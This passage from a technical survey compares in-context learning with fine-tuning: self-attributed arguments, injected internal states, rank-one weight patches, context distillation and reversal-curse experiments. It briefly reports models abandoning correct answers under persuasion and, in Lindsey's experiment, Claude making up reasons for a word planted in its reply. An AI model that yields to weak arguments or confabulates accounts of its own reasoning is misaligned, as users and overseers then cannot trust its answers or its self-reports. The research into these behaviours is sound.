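In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of truthfully telling a model that it had written an argument. They first instructed each of seven models to write the strongest possible argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. In one version of the challenge they gave no source for the argument, and in the other they added that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session".

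The model had written the argument in both versions, so only the label differed. On average, models abandoned a correct answer 48.7% of the time without the label and 55.7% with it, a rise of 7.1 points before rounding. All seven did so more often with the label. The rise was largest for two small models, Qwen3.5-4B (18.7 points) and Qwen3.5-9B (15.0), followed by GPT-5.1 (7.0). It was under one point for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama abandoned correct answers 97.3% of the time even without the label, so its rate could hardly rise.

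In the latitude experiment, models were less likely to change an answer when the prompt attributed it to them. In this experiment, the prompt attributed the challenge to the model, which made the model more likely to abandon the answer it had just given. Both results would make sense if models give extra weight to whatever the prompt calls theirs, whether it supports or contradicts their current answer. A general tendency to be consistent would not explain both, because the models in this experiment became less consistent with their latest answer.

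Some of that extra weight may be reasonable. The label presented the argument as the model's own earlier answer to "the same question" and left out that the researchers had ordered it to defend a wrong option. Evidence that it once reasoned its way to a different answer gives a model some grounds for doubt. The researchers also didn't test a label that named another model as the author, so part of the rise could come from naming any source at all.

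Nikeghbal and colleagues also varied who actually wrote the argument without labelling its author, which none of the other experiments did. With ten-sentence arguments, models gave way to their own 50.2% of the time and to those of other models 48.6% of the time. Authorship therefore made little difference on average, but individual models differed more. Qwen3.5-4B gave way 10.2 percentage points less often to other models' arguments than to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B gave way 4.0 points more often.

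The arguments differed in quality as well as authorship, so these results may not come from models recognising their own writing. The models that were hardest to persuade tended to write the most persuasive arguments. GPT-5.1 was one of them, and it was persuaded 5.8 points less often by other models' arguments than by its own, which could be because those arguments were weaker. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have had to match the arguments for persuasiveness.

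### Telling inserted words from intended ones

A model may also be able to detect that someone else has written part of its reply. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, Claude reads a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly and has to name the first word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in "bread" as Claude's reply, then asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude usually says it was an accident and offers a more fitting word.

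This could be common sense, since anyone reading the conversation can see that "bread" is an odd reply. Lindsey therefore repeated the test with the same text but changed the model's internal states. He used the model's activity on the word "bread" to compute a pattern representing the concept, then added that pattern to the states that came before the reply. Claude now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models tested.

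The change in Claude's answer must come from the altered states, because the words and the weights were identical. As a model reads a prompt, its states carry information about what it is likely to say next, and it can reuse them when it processes later tokens. Claude's answer seems to depend partly on whether the reply fits those states, and not only on whose turn the reply is in, since "bread" was in the assistant's turn both times.

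The check can detect a poor fit between a reply and the model's predictions, which often, but not always, means that someone else wrote the reply. It is not a memory of having written something. In ordinary use nobody edits the model's states, so replaying a transcript restores them. If somebody inserted the word that Claude was about to generate anyway, the check should find nothing wrong. Random sampling will also occasionally make a model produce a word it had given a very low probability, and it might then classify its own word as someone else's.

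Authorship could therefore affect a model with fixed weights even when every label stays the same, if the other author writes things the model would not have written. The latitude and survey experiments were unlikely to detect this, because replies of one letter or one word are too short to show much recognisable style. The counterarguments were long enough, but they were in the user's message, where a model's own writing would not normally appear. A better test would put long replies from two models, matched for content and quality, in the assistant's turn and compare what each model does next. Huang and colleagues swapped replies in the assistant's turn, but the content changed along with the author.

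## Whether a change in weights can replace a transcript

In the experiments described so far, the weights stayed fixed and the model read the history as text. A developer could instead delete the transcript and change the weights, hoping the model would answer as if the transcript were still in its context. For any single step of an answer, there is almost always a weight change that does this exactly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research derive a formula for it in *Learning without training* (2025).

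### An exact replacement at one token

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two main parts each. An attention layer takes the list of numbers that represents the current token and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W. This network handles each token separately, so the transcript can affect it only through the attention layer's output.

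Let a be the attention layer's output for a token when the transcript is missing, and a′ its output when the transcript is there. With the transcript, the network starts by computing Wa′. To get the same result without it, we need a matrix M, often called a patch, that satisfies

(W + M)a = Wa′

In other words, M has to turn a into W(a′ − a). This matrix does so:

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying M by a produces the factor aᵀa, which equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. Everything after the multiplication by W then receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same. M is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA adapter of width 1. Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the matrices that would work, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a.

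The formula requires that a is not zero, because any matrix times zero is zero. It also assumes a block without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Real transformers have skip connections, so the transcript's effect can bypass W. For these models, the theorem adds a second correction, a′ − a, to the bias, a list of numbers that the block adds at the end. Applying both corrections block by block reproduces the output of the whole stack. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the patched and original computations differed by about a millionth.

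Many recent models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put the second correction into a set of scaling numbers instead, and proved the result for the designs behind Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model never saw the prompt, but it produced the same tokens as the original model with almost exactly the same scores. (Innocenti and Achour independently extended the theorem in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), but left language models to future work.)

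This is the strongest argument that context and weights are interchangeable, but the theorem's condition is easy to satisfy because M has as many free entries as W and has to give the right result for only one input. Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity holds for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training, so it can't show that a model learns anything from its context. They also stress that the model never computes the patch and only produces the output that a patched model would have produced.

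The formula still requires the transcript, because computing a′ means running the model on it and the patch is valid for only one token. Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed all the patches for every new token of the Mars forecast, each time absorbing the prompt and everything generated so far into the weights.

### One patch for several questions

A lasting update has to work for questions that nobody has asked yet. A small example shows why this is harder. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and let each input be a list of two numbers. Suppose the transcript moves one query's input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and another's from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The formula gives these two patches, written row by row:

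M₁ = [0 0; 1 0]  and  M₂ = [0 0; 0 1]

Neither patch works for the other query, but adding both to W gives [1 0; 1 2], which is right for both. Now take a query whose input is (1, 1) and which the transcript leaves alone:

| Input without the transcript | Target | With M₁ | With M₂ | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
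| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |

No other matrix would work, because the first two rows determine all four entries and the resulting matrix gets the last row wrong. A matrix is linear, so its shift for (1, 1) must be the sum of its shifts for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Attention has no such restriction, because the weight it gives each earlier token depends non-linearly on the query. A transcript in which a user mentions a gluten allergy should change the answer to a question about dinner but not to one about prime numbers. Having an exact patch for every query therefore doesn't provide one patch that is exact for all of them.

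Real models can match many more queries than this. If the inputs are lists of 4,096 numbers, one matrix can match up to 4,096 independent queries exactly, and a model has many matrices. The example also requires the numbers right after W to match, although different numbers there could still lead to the same final answer. Dherin and colleagues suggest, based on their result, that no single fixed update can in general represent a context exactly.

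An approximate patch may still be good enough. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025), Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues choose the one matrix M that minimises the total squared error over a set of sample queries:

Σ |Maᵢ − W(aᵢ′ − aᵢ)|²

In the small example, this compromise misses all three targets by two thirds. The researchers tried the method on the smallest Gemma 3 model tested above, with one billion weights, adding a lasting correction for the average shift as well. The scores are percentages:

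| Task | Prompt in context | Patch without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The translation score measures similarity in meaning, while the others count correct answers. Ten sample problems were enough to make the patch for the arithmetic task. A patch for rewriting toxic sentences also removed as much toxicity as the full instruction, although its rewrites kept somewhat less of the original meaning.

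The dictionary patch depended heavily on the wording of the query. Mazzawi and colleagues computed it from queries such as "the value of M["key"] is". When they asked for the same entries in other words, for example "what is stored in M under the key", accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. With only two entries in the dictionary, it stayed at 100%. They did not report a score for the new wordings with the dictionary in the context, but the size of the drop suggests that the patch had partly stored answers to particular sentences.

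An instruction such as "Sum the numbers" changes the processing of every input in much the same way, so a single patch may be enough, whereas a dictionary has to change the answer to each query differently. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) supports the point about instructions. It fits one map from a model's internal states under one question, such as "Are there people?", to its states under another, such as "How many people?", and tests the map on new inputs. The results suggest that changing the instruction transforms the states in a fairly simple way. The poor score on capitals is harder to explain this way, because that instruction is also the same for every country.

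### Is reading examples a form of training?

A more ambitious claim is that a model which reads examples in its context trains on them as it reads. Models normally learn by gradient descent, which means measuring the error on some examples, working out which small change to the weights would reduce it fastest, and making that change. Take a simple model that predicts y as Wx. With N examples and a step size η, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

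ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The prediction is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Attention does something similar when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up what they contain.

Suppose the context gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and η/N is 0.2. Gradient descent changes W from 0 to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. A suitable attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6 from the examples without changing any weights.

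In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed an attention layer that exactly matches one step of gradient descent, though this required removing softmax, the non-linear step that turns attention scores into proportions. They also trained a single attention layer on many small regression problems, and its predictions were almost the same as those of gradient descent. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) brings softmax back by matching the attention layer to a trained linear model with transformed inputs.

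Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a transformer's ability to imitate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do so. The regression models were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The constructed layers also differ from real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's own matrices have a far smaller share of zeros.

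Their other main argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning more than it affects gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so shuffling them has no effect, whereas shuffling the examples in a language model's context changes its answers. Some forms of training take examples one at a time and are therefore sensitive to order, but in tests on LLaMA-7B they were much less sensitive than in-context learning.

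Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after each kind of learning. The lists for fine-tuning and in-context learning overlapped less than the lists for two orderings of the same examples in context. But the lists from different fine-tuning runs also overlapped little with each other, which weakens this evidence. The runs also lasted 200 passes through the examples, while the theory concerns one or a few steps.

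A more recent experiment shows how much order can matter. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100. A straight line divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". When the two labels strictly alternated in the context, the model ignored the numbers and gave each pair it was tested on the label that came next in the pattern, even if the context already included that pair with its correct label. Batch gradient descent could not have produced this behaviour, because it averages over the examples and so loses their order.

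Confavreux and colleagues think their results fit better with a model that uses the examples to infer what task it faces, relying on tendencies learned in its original training. (A theory of personas, covered later, similarly treats context and training as two ways to shift one belief about which character is speaking.) Dherin and colleagues write the successive patches for a growing context as steps of gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way. In their regression models, the patches pointed in nearly the same direction as real fine-tuning updates. The gradient-descent account therefore has some support in small models built for the purpose, but the evidence from ordinary language models is mostly against it.

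### Training a model to answer as if it had the transcript

Context distillation doesn't depend on any of these theories. It trains the model until its answers without the transcript match the answers it used to give with it. Let C be the transcript, q a later prompt and y an answer to it. The original weights θ stay fixed, and training adjusts a copy θ′ to minimise

Σ KL( P(next token | C, q, y so far; θ) ‖ P(next token | q, y so far; θ′) )

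The sum runs over the training prompts and over each token of their answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p log(p/r)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the original model with the transcript assigns 90% probability to Yes and 10% to No, and the trained model without it assigns 60% to Yes and 40% to No, the divergence is about 0.23.

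Distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning on a transcript. Suppose a user said on Monday that she can't eat gluten. Fine-tuning on the assistant's side of that conversation makes the model more likely to write Monday's replies again. Distillation trains it to answer as it would after reading the conversation, for example by suggesting gluten-free dinners on Friday.

The objective guarantees a match only on the prompts in the sum, and only if training brings the divergence to zero. If every training prompt asks about dinner, the model can succeed by suggesting gluten-free dinners to every user, and it might still be unable to answer "What did I tell you on Monday?" In the example with two-number inputs, the combined patch would get a perfect distillation score on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and still be wrong on (1, 1). Results on other prompts depend on how the model generalises, which later experiments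 with invented facts measure.

A model trained to reproduce another model's outputs may also work differently inside, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu note in *IA2* (2025). The patches of Dherin and colleagues avoid this problem because they reproduce the output of every block, which ordinary training does not require.

### What differs inside the model

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the internal states of their models. They either put up to 200 examples of each class in Llama3-8B's context or fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order. The two methods gave similar accuracy on new pairs. They then recorded the state at each of the model's 32 layers, at the last token, for all 10,000 possible pairs, and measured how similar these states were to one another.

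In the early layers, the states from fine-tuning and in-context learning looked alike. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's states had collapsed into two opposite groups, one for each label, and little else about the numbers was visible. With the examples in context, the states kept varying from pair to pair throughout the model. Qwen3-8B showed the same difference. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter reduced the collapse, but the states still looked much more like those from full fine-tuning than those from in-context learning.

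Unlike fine-tuning, the context also left some information in the model's states about which pairs the model had already read, separate from the rule it had learned from them. Pairs that had appeared as examples in the context produced noticeably similar states, even when their labels differed.

The two versions also made different mistakes. With few examples, the model using its context tended to give a new pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. It also favoured rules close to "which number is larger?" more strongly than the fine-tuned model did. The fine-tuned model was more confident throughout. Confavreux and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the differences in states and in behaviour occur together, not that one causes the other.

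*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The researchers either gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models five worked examples in context or fine-tuned them with LoRA to about the same accuracy. In the later layers, the fine-tuned models' states grouped more clearly by answer letter than those of the models given examples.

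In the early layers, the models with examples in context grouped questions by subject. On a scale where 0 means no match between groups and subjects and 1 means a perfect match, Llama3-8B reached 0.82 with five examples and stayed below 0.27 with none. Part of this may be an artefact of repeated text. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so prompts on the same subject probably contained the same five examples, and that alone could have made their internal states similar.

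Mishra and colleagues looked at the outputs of the attention layers instead. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, with one to four billion weights, a few labelled examples in context or fine-tuned them on the same examples. The two sets of outputs were most alike near the first and last layers and least alike in the middle. This doesn't quite agree with Doimo and colleagues, who found clear differences in the early and late layers. The different methods may explain this, because two states can point in similar directions and still fall into different groups when a researcher compares them with thousands of others.

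*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning as ways to create six specialised versions of a model. Fine-tuning moved the six versions' states 1.4 to 6.8 times as far apart as prompting did, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Longer or gentler training would presumably change these figures, so they are hard to apply to fine-tuning in general.

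None of this means that weights are unable to hold what a context provides. Mishra and colleagues tested that by training models to reproduce the attention outputs they had produced with examples in context. They then fine-tuned the models on the correct labels as usual. With four examples of film reviews labelled by sentiment, a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy on new reviews (%) |
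|---|---|
| Examples in context | 85.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2 |
| Matching the attention outputs only | 82.7 |
| Matching, then fine-tuning | 90.4 |

The matching step used only a small LoRA adapter and the same four examples. Its benefit varied. On a set of true-or-false questions, the combined method scored 62.4%, compared with 66.0% for examples in context and 52.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Still, changing the training target closed much of the gap on the film reviews, even though the information was still stored in the weights. The adapter could therefore represent a solution that ordinary fine-tuning had not found.

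## Invented facts read in the prompt or learned by fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested how well models could answer questions about things that invented facts implied but never stated. They either fine-tuned a model on the facts or put the same facts in its context. Models usually answered better with the facts in context, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the kind of inference.

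### Four sets of invented facts

The facts had to be new, because a model that calls dogs warm-blooded may have learned that from the internet before the experiment. In three of the four main datasets, the researchers also replaced the words with short nonsense words that sound like English.

| Dataset | Training material | Example | A correct test answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 examples about fictional people | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Her name, given the description |
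| Comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | All glon are yomp. All troff are glon | All troff are yomp |
| Hierarchy | 110 categories in 2,200 short articles | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |

The celebrities come from an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues, which showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot give A when asked who or what B is (the "reversal curse"). For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description in the training data. For the others, the data includes both orders in separate examples, which provides evidence that the relation works both ways.

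The hierarchy copies a real one, with "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Each category has its own properties and inherits those of the categories above it. The articles are 4 to 20 sentences long and loosely resemble Wikipedia entries.

The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test reading in the prompt, the researchers joined the documents and put them before the question. With the largest datasets, they used only a random eighth of the documents, because much of the content was repeated and the model did worse with very long contexts.

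They scored answers by likelihood. For each candidate answer a, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, they computed

score(a) = Σ log P(aⱼ | prompt, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁; θ)

and counted the candidate with the highest score as the model's choice. The model never saw the list of candidates. This is a lenient test, because a model can pass by slightly preferring the right answer even if it would never write that answer itself.

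### How far each route generalised

The gap was widest for the celebrities. With the dataset in its context, Gemini picked the right name from a description almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although random guessing among the four names would have been right 25% of the time.

The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question was. The gap therefore partly reflects this bias, as well as a failure to reverse facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reduced the bias in a later experiment on the same celebrities by also training the model to produce all the names at random. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question.

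Reading had a smaller but still noticeable advantage on the nonsense comparisons, perhaps because of the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score of the model that read the facts in its prompt fell considerably. Fine-tuning may make such words more familiar, so these datasets could understate the advantage of reading.

On the syllogisms, reading the facts in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still beat chance. A model can complete some syllogisms by association. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", the statement "All X include Z" is both likely and correct. If "all" becomes "some", the same association leads to a conclusion that doesn't follow.

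The hierarchy had four tests:

- On reworded training facts, reading was somewhat better than fine-tuning.
- On reversals, reading was clearly better, but fine-tuning also beat chance.
- On syllogisms, which combine two facts from the articles, reading was again clearly better.
- On held-out categories, reading helped very little. The articles state only which larger category each of these belongs to, and the questions cover everything that follows from that.

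The results on reversals in the hierarchy qualify the reversal curse. A fine-tuned model may be able to work out that eagles are birds from "birds include eagles" because other sentences mention that eagles have wings, while a lone fact about Daphne Barrington has no such support. The lenient scoring may also have helped. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) required models to produce the answer, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with four billion weights scored near zero on reversals in this hierarchy too.

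The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some of the hierarchy tests, including the syllogisms, when it read the facts in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them.

### Why training works in one direction

A model trained to predict the next token learns from "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" to make the description more probable after the name. A question that starts from the description needs the opposite probability:

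Training raises P(description | name).

The question needs P(name | description).

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the training sentence does not directly reinforce predicting the name from the description. The model is trained to predict the name, but only before it has seen the description. This asymmetry matters much less when the sentence is in the context, because the model can attend to both halves before it answers.

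Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested whether fine-tuning is too brief to teach a model that relations can be reversed. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities and on the reversals of 19,800 of those facts, holding out the other 200. Some training sequences showed a fact and its reversal together. The model learned to recall the facts and could reverse a fact that was in its context, but it scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals, even though it had seen the other 99% of the facts in both directions.

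Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a different training format can help. They showed the model a sentence with parts blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and trained it on the latter. When the blank covers the name, the model has to predict the name after reading the description. The Gemma model then answered 45.0% of the celebrity reversals and 16.7% of the nonsense comparisons correctly. When the researchers never blanked out the name, both scores fell to zero. They conclude that the model had learned a second, separate entry for the reversed fact, so they call the generalisation an illusion.

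### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

If a model can reverse facts while reading, a developer can have it do so before training and add the results to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues call this augmentation. In their local version, the model receives one sentence and writes rewordings and reversals. For example, it could turn "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering". In their global version, the model receives the whole dataset and one document from it, and writes out what follows from combining them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the original documents and the new sentences.

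This brought fine-tuning to about the level of reading on the celebrities, and above it on the comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. It even improved answers about reworded training facts, which required no reversal.

Training on a model's inferences can work better than the method that produced them, and Lampinen explained why in a May 2026 talk at Stanford's *CS25*, a seminar on transformers. According to Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2026), an automatic summary of the talk, a model that reads the dataset has one chance to make the right connection when it is asked the question. During augmentation, it writes many chains of reasoning, so one of them is more likely to contain the connection. The likelihood scoring also prevented the reading model from reasoning before it answered, whereas the global augmentation produced long written inferences.

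Augmentation adds only facts that the documents already imply. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Augmentation draws this conclusion in advance and adds it to the data as a sentence the model can learn.

Augmentation helped more when the researchers split the documents into single sentences. They suggest that a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text makes likely. A token with a probability of 98% adds about 0.02 to the training loss, while one with a probability of 5% adds about 3. When a reversal comes right after the original fact, the model can easily predict it by looking back at that fact, without storing the reversal.

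A practical weakness of augmentation is that the developer has to create the right inferences before anyone asks the questions. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether its benefits carry over to facts that nobody has augmented. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies and augmented only one. Augmentation gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the unaugmented hierarchy. They think even its advantage on the hardest reversals in the augmented hierarchy came mostly from augmented sentences that matched the test questions exactly.

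### Recalling a fact before using it

A fine-tuned model could also write down the facts it has learned, which puts them in its context, and then reason from them. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini to do this by first showing it a few examples of suitable reasoning, then using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The comparison models without written reasoning were also trained with reinforcement learning, so it alone could not explain the difference.

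On syllogisms, the trained model did nearly as well as a model with the whole dataset in its context. To work out that gruds are warm-blooded, it can recall that gruds are abmes, then that abmes are warm-blooded, and it learned both facts in that direction. This reasoning also transferred to the second hierarchy, on which the model had never practised it.

Reversals were harder when no chain of other facts led to the answer. In one question, the model had to name the person described as "the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken". It went through the celebrities it could recall and checked each one's description. It rejected Cassidy Hammond (an architect), Tessa Montgomery (a hoverboard racer) and Maxwell Alderwood (a mystery writer), and kept looking.

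This works because checking a name uses the fact in the direction the model learned it. But the model has to produce the right name first, and it often makes mistakes when checking. Reasoning improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but accuracy on a single attempt remained low and well below that of reading the facts in the prompt. Checking every known person would also become impractical with many facts.

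### Learning rules from examples

Some training material teaches a general rule instead of separate facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested how well models learn such a rule using "derivatoids", an invented operation loosely modelled on derivatives in calculus. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), with further rules for combining expressions. They tested the models on combinations that the examples had not covered. With few examples, reading them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. More examples made little difference to reading but steadily improved the results of fine-tuning.

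In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues compared the two routes on six artificial languages without any meaning, which they built from two grammars and three sets of symbols. In one grammar, a unit can become either "3 1" or "1 2 3", larger units consist of smaller ones, and the result is a long string of digits. The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 strings, either by training the models on them for 50 passes or by putting them in the prompt, repeated up to 16 times.

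Comparing the probabilities of correct strings would not be fair, because a prompt full of examples changes those probabilities for reasons unrelated to grammar. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether each model could tell correct strings from incorrect ones. They made the incorrect strings by changing, adding or deleting tokens, or by choosing tokens at random. Their measure, known as AUC, is

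AUC = P(a correct string gets a lower loss than an incorrect one)

with both strings drawn at random and ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Fine-tuning did better than reading in the prompt on new strings from the language the models had learned, although reading came close for some models. The two methods did equally well on a different language, and both succeeded only if it was close to the original. Changing the type of symbols while keeping the same grammar affected reading but not fine-tuning. Larger models were better at reading, but size made no such difference to fine-tuning.

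Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions of a model gave to the same strings. The probabilities were similar while the models had only partly learned the language, then diverged as the models got better at it. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Confavreux and colleagues that internal states and mistakes can differ even when accuracy is equal.

Earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning gave conflicting results about which was better. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to unequal conditions. Some studies used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods, and others fine-tuned for only one or a few passes over the training data. The result from Ghosh and colleagues may not extend to models much larger than 13 billion weights, especially because in-context learning improved with model size.

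### Evidence scattered over thousands of examples

The strongest case for training comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions such as how far "City 50337" is from Sydney. The city was Paris, but none of the training examples included this fact. The comparison cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, and the distances included random errors of up to 200 kilometres.

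The training set contained 25,225 examples about five hidden cities. After training, with none of these examples in its context and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked to choose a common food in the city from five options, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong ones, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

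Treutlein and colleagues tried four other tasks, including coins with unknown biases and unnamed mathematical functions. Fine-tuning did better on average than in-context examples in all five tasks. With the examples in context, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baselines on the city task and essentially failed on the coin task. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on the city task but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

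The coins show why training suits this kind of evidence. If a coin lands heads k times in n examples, the training loss for predicting heads with probability p is

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = k/n. A coin that lands heads in 70 of 100 examples therefore pushes the prediction towards 70%. Averaging is built into the training, and the model doesn't need to remember any particular flip. The surprising part is that it can sometimes describe the result in words, though it does so unreliably. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin generally preferred it more strongly.

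The comparison was unbalanced, however. The models saw at most 200 examples in context but up to 32,000 relevant ones in training. More examples in context might not have helped much, because going from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement. A more serious limitation is that the models given examples in context could not write out any reasoning. Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on a globe, but finding it takes calculation, and GPT-3.5 had to answer immediately. Treutlein and colleagues left reasoning over the examples to future work. They also chose the tasks to show what training can do, and say they don't expect it to beat in-context learning in general.

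Prior knowledge helped the models, but it could also mislead them. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models tended to answer Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could invert functions such as x + 14. This is compatible with the reversal curse, because a model that recognises the function can use what it already knows about subtraction, but has no comparable way to get from a description to the arbitrary name of an invented celebrity.

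Later work suggests that this kind of learning can be quite simple inside the model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines several tasks in which fine-tuned models draw conclusions that no training example states. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal states can make it generalise in the same way. Such a shift could push the model's answers about City 50337 towards Paris, but it could not supply a different name for each of a hundred descriptions. Similarly, a single patch worked better for a general instruction than for a long dictionary.

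### Which inferences suit which route

Training is well suited to information that many examples support in the same way, such as a grammar or the location of a city. A trained model can also answer new questions when familiar associations point to the right answer. It can guess that eagles have wings from what it learned about other birds, although the same kind of guess would lead it to conclude that penguins can fly. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a larger hierarchy. In one, members of a category shared many properties, which made such guesses possible, and a model trained from scratch did fairly well on the reversals. In the other, the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy and had similar properties, and the model's scores dropped.

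Reading works better than fine-tuning when a model has to use a fact in a way the source text does not show. The relevant text must be in the context, and the model must already know how to make the inference. For example, a model fine-tuned on a user's sentence "My sister's dentist is Dr Okafor" might name the dentist when asked about the sister, yet fail to say who Dr Okafor is. A capable model with the sentence in its context can easily answer both questions.

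An application can keep the original text and fetch it when a question needs it, even if the model has already trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by placing the relevant document in the context along with several irrelevant ones. Their small model did very well on the reversals it had failed before, but it had to learn to use such documents from training sequences that showed a fact and its reversal together. When they removed those sequences, it answered only about 12% correctly, even with the relevant document in the context.

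The researchers made sure the right document was in the prompt, whereas a real application has to find it. This may be easy, at least for reversals, because a search for "Okafor" finds the user's sentence whether the name comes at the beginning or the end.

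## A growing history kept in weights, in summaries or in full

In most of the experiments with invented facts, the model learned everything in one round of training and answered questions immediately afterwards. But an assistant in regular use receives new material every day. If a developer trains it each night, every update changes weights that hold the results of earlier updates and can damage what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the history as text causes a similar problem once it outgrows the context, because the application then has to summarise it, and later summarise the summary.

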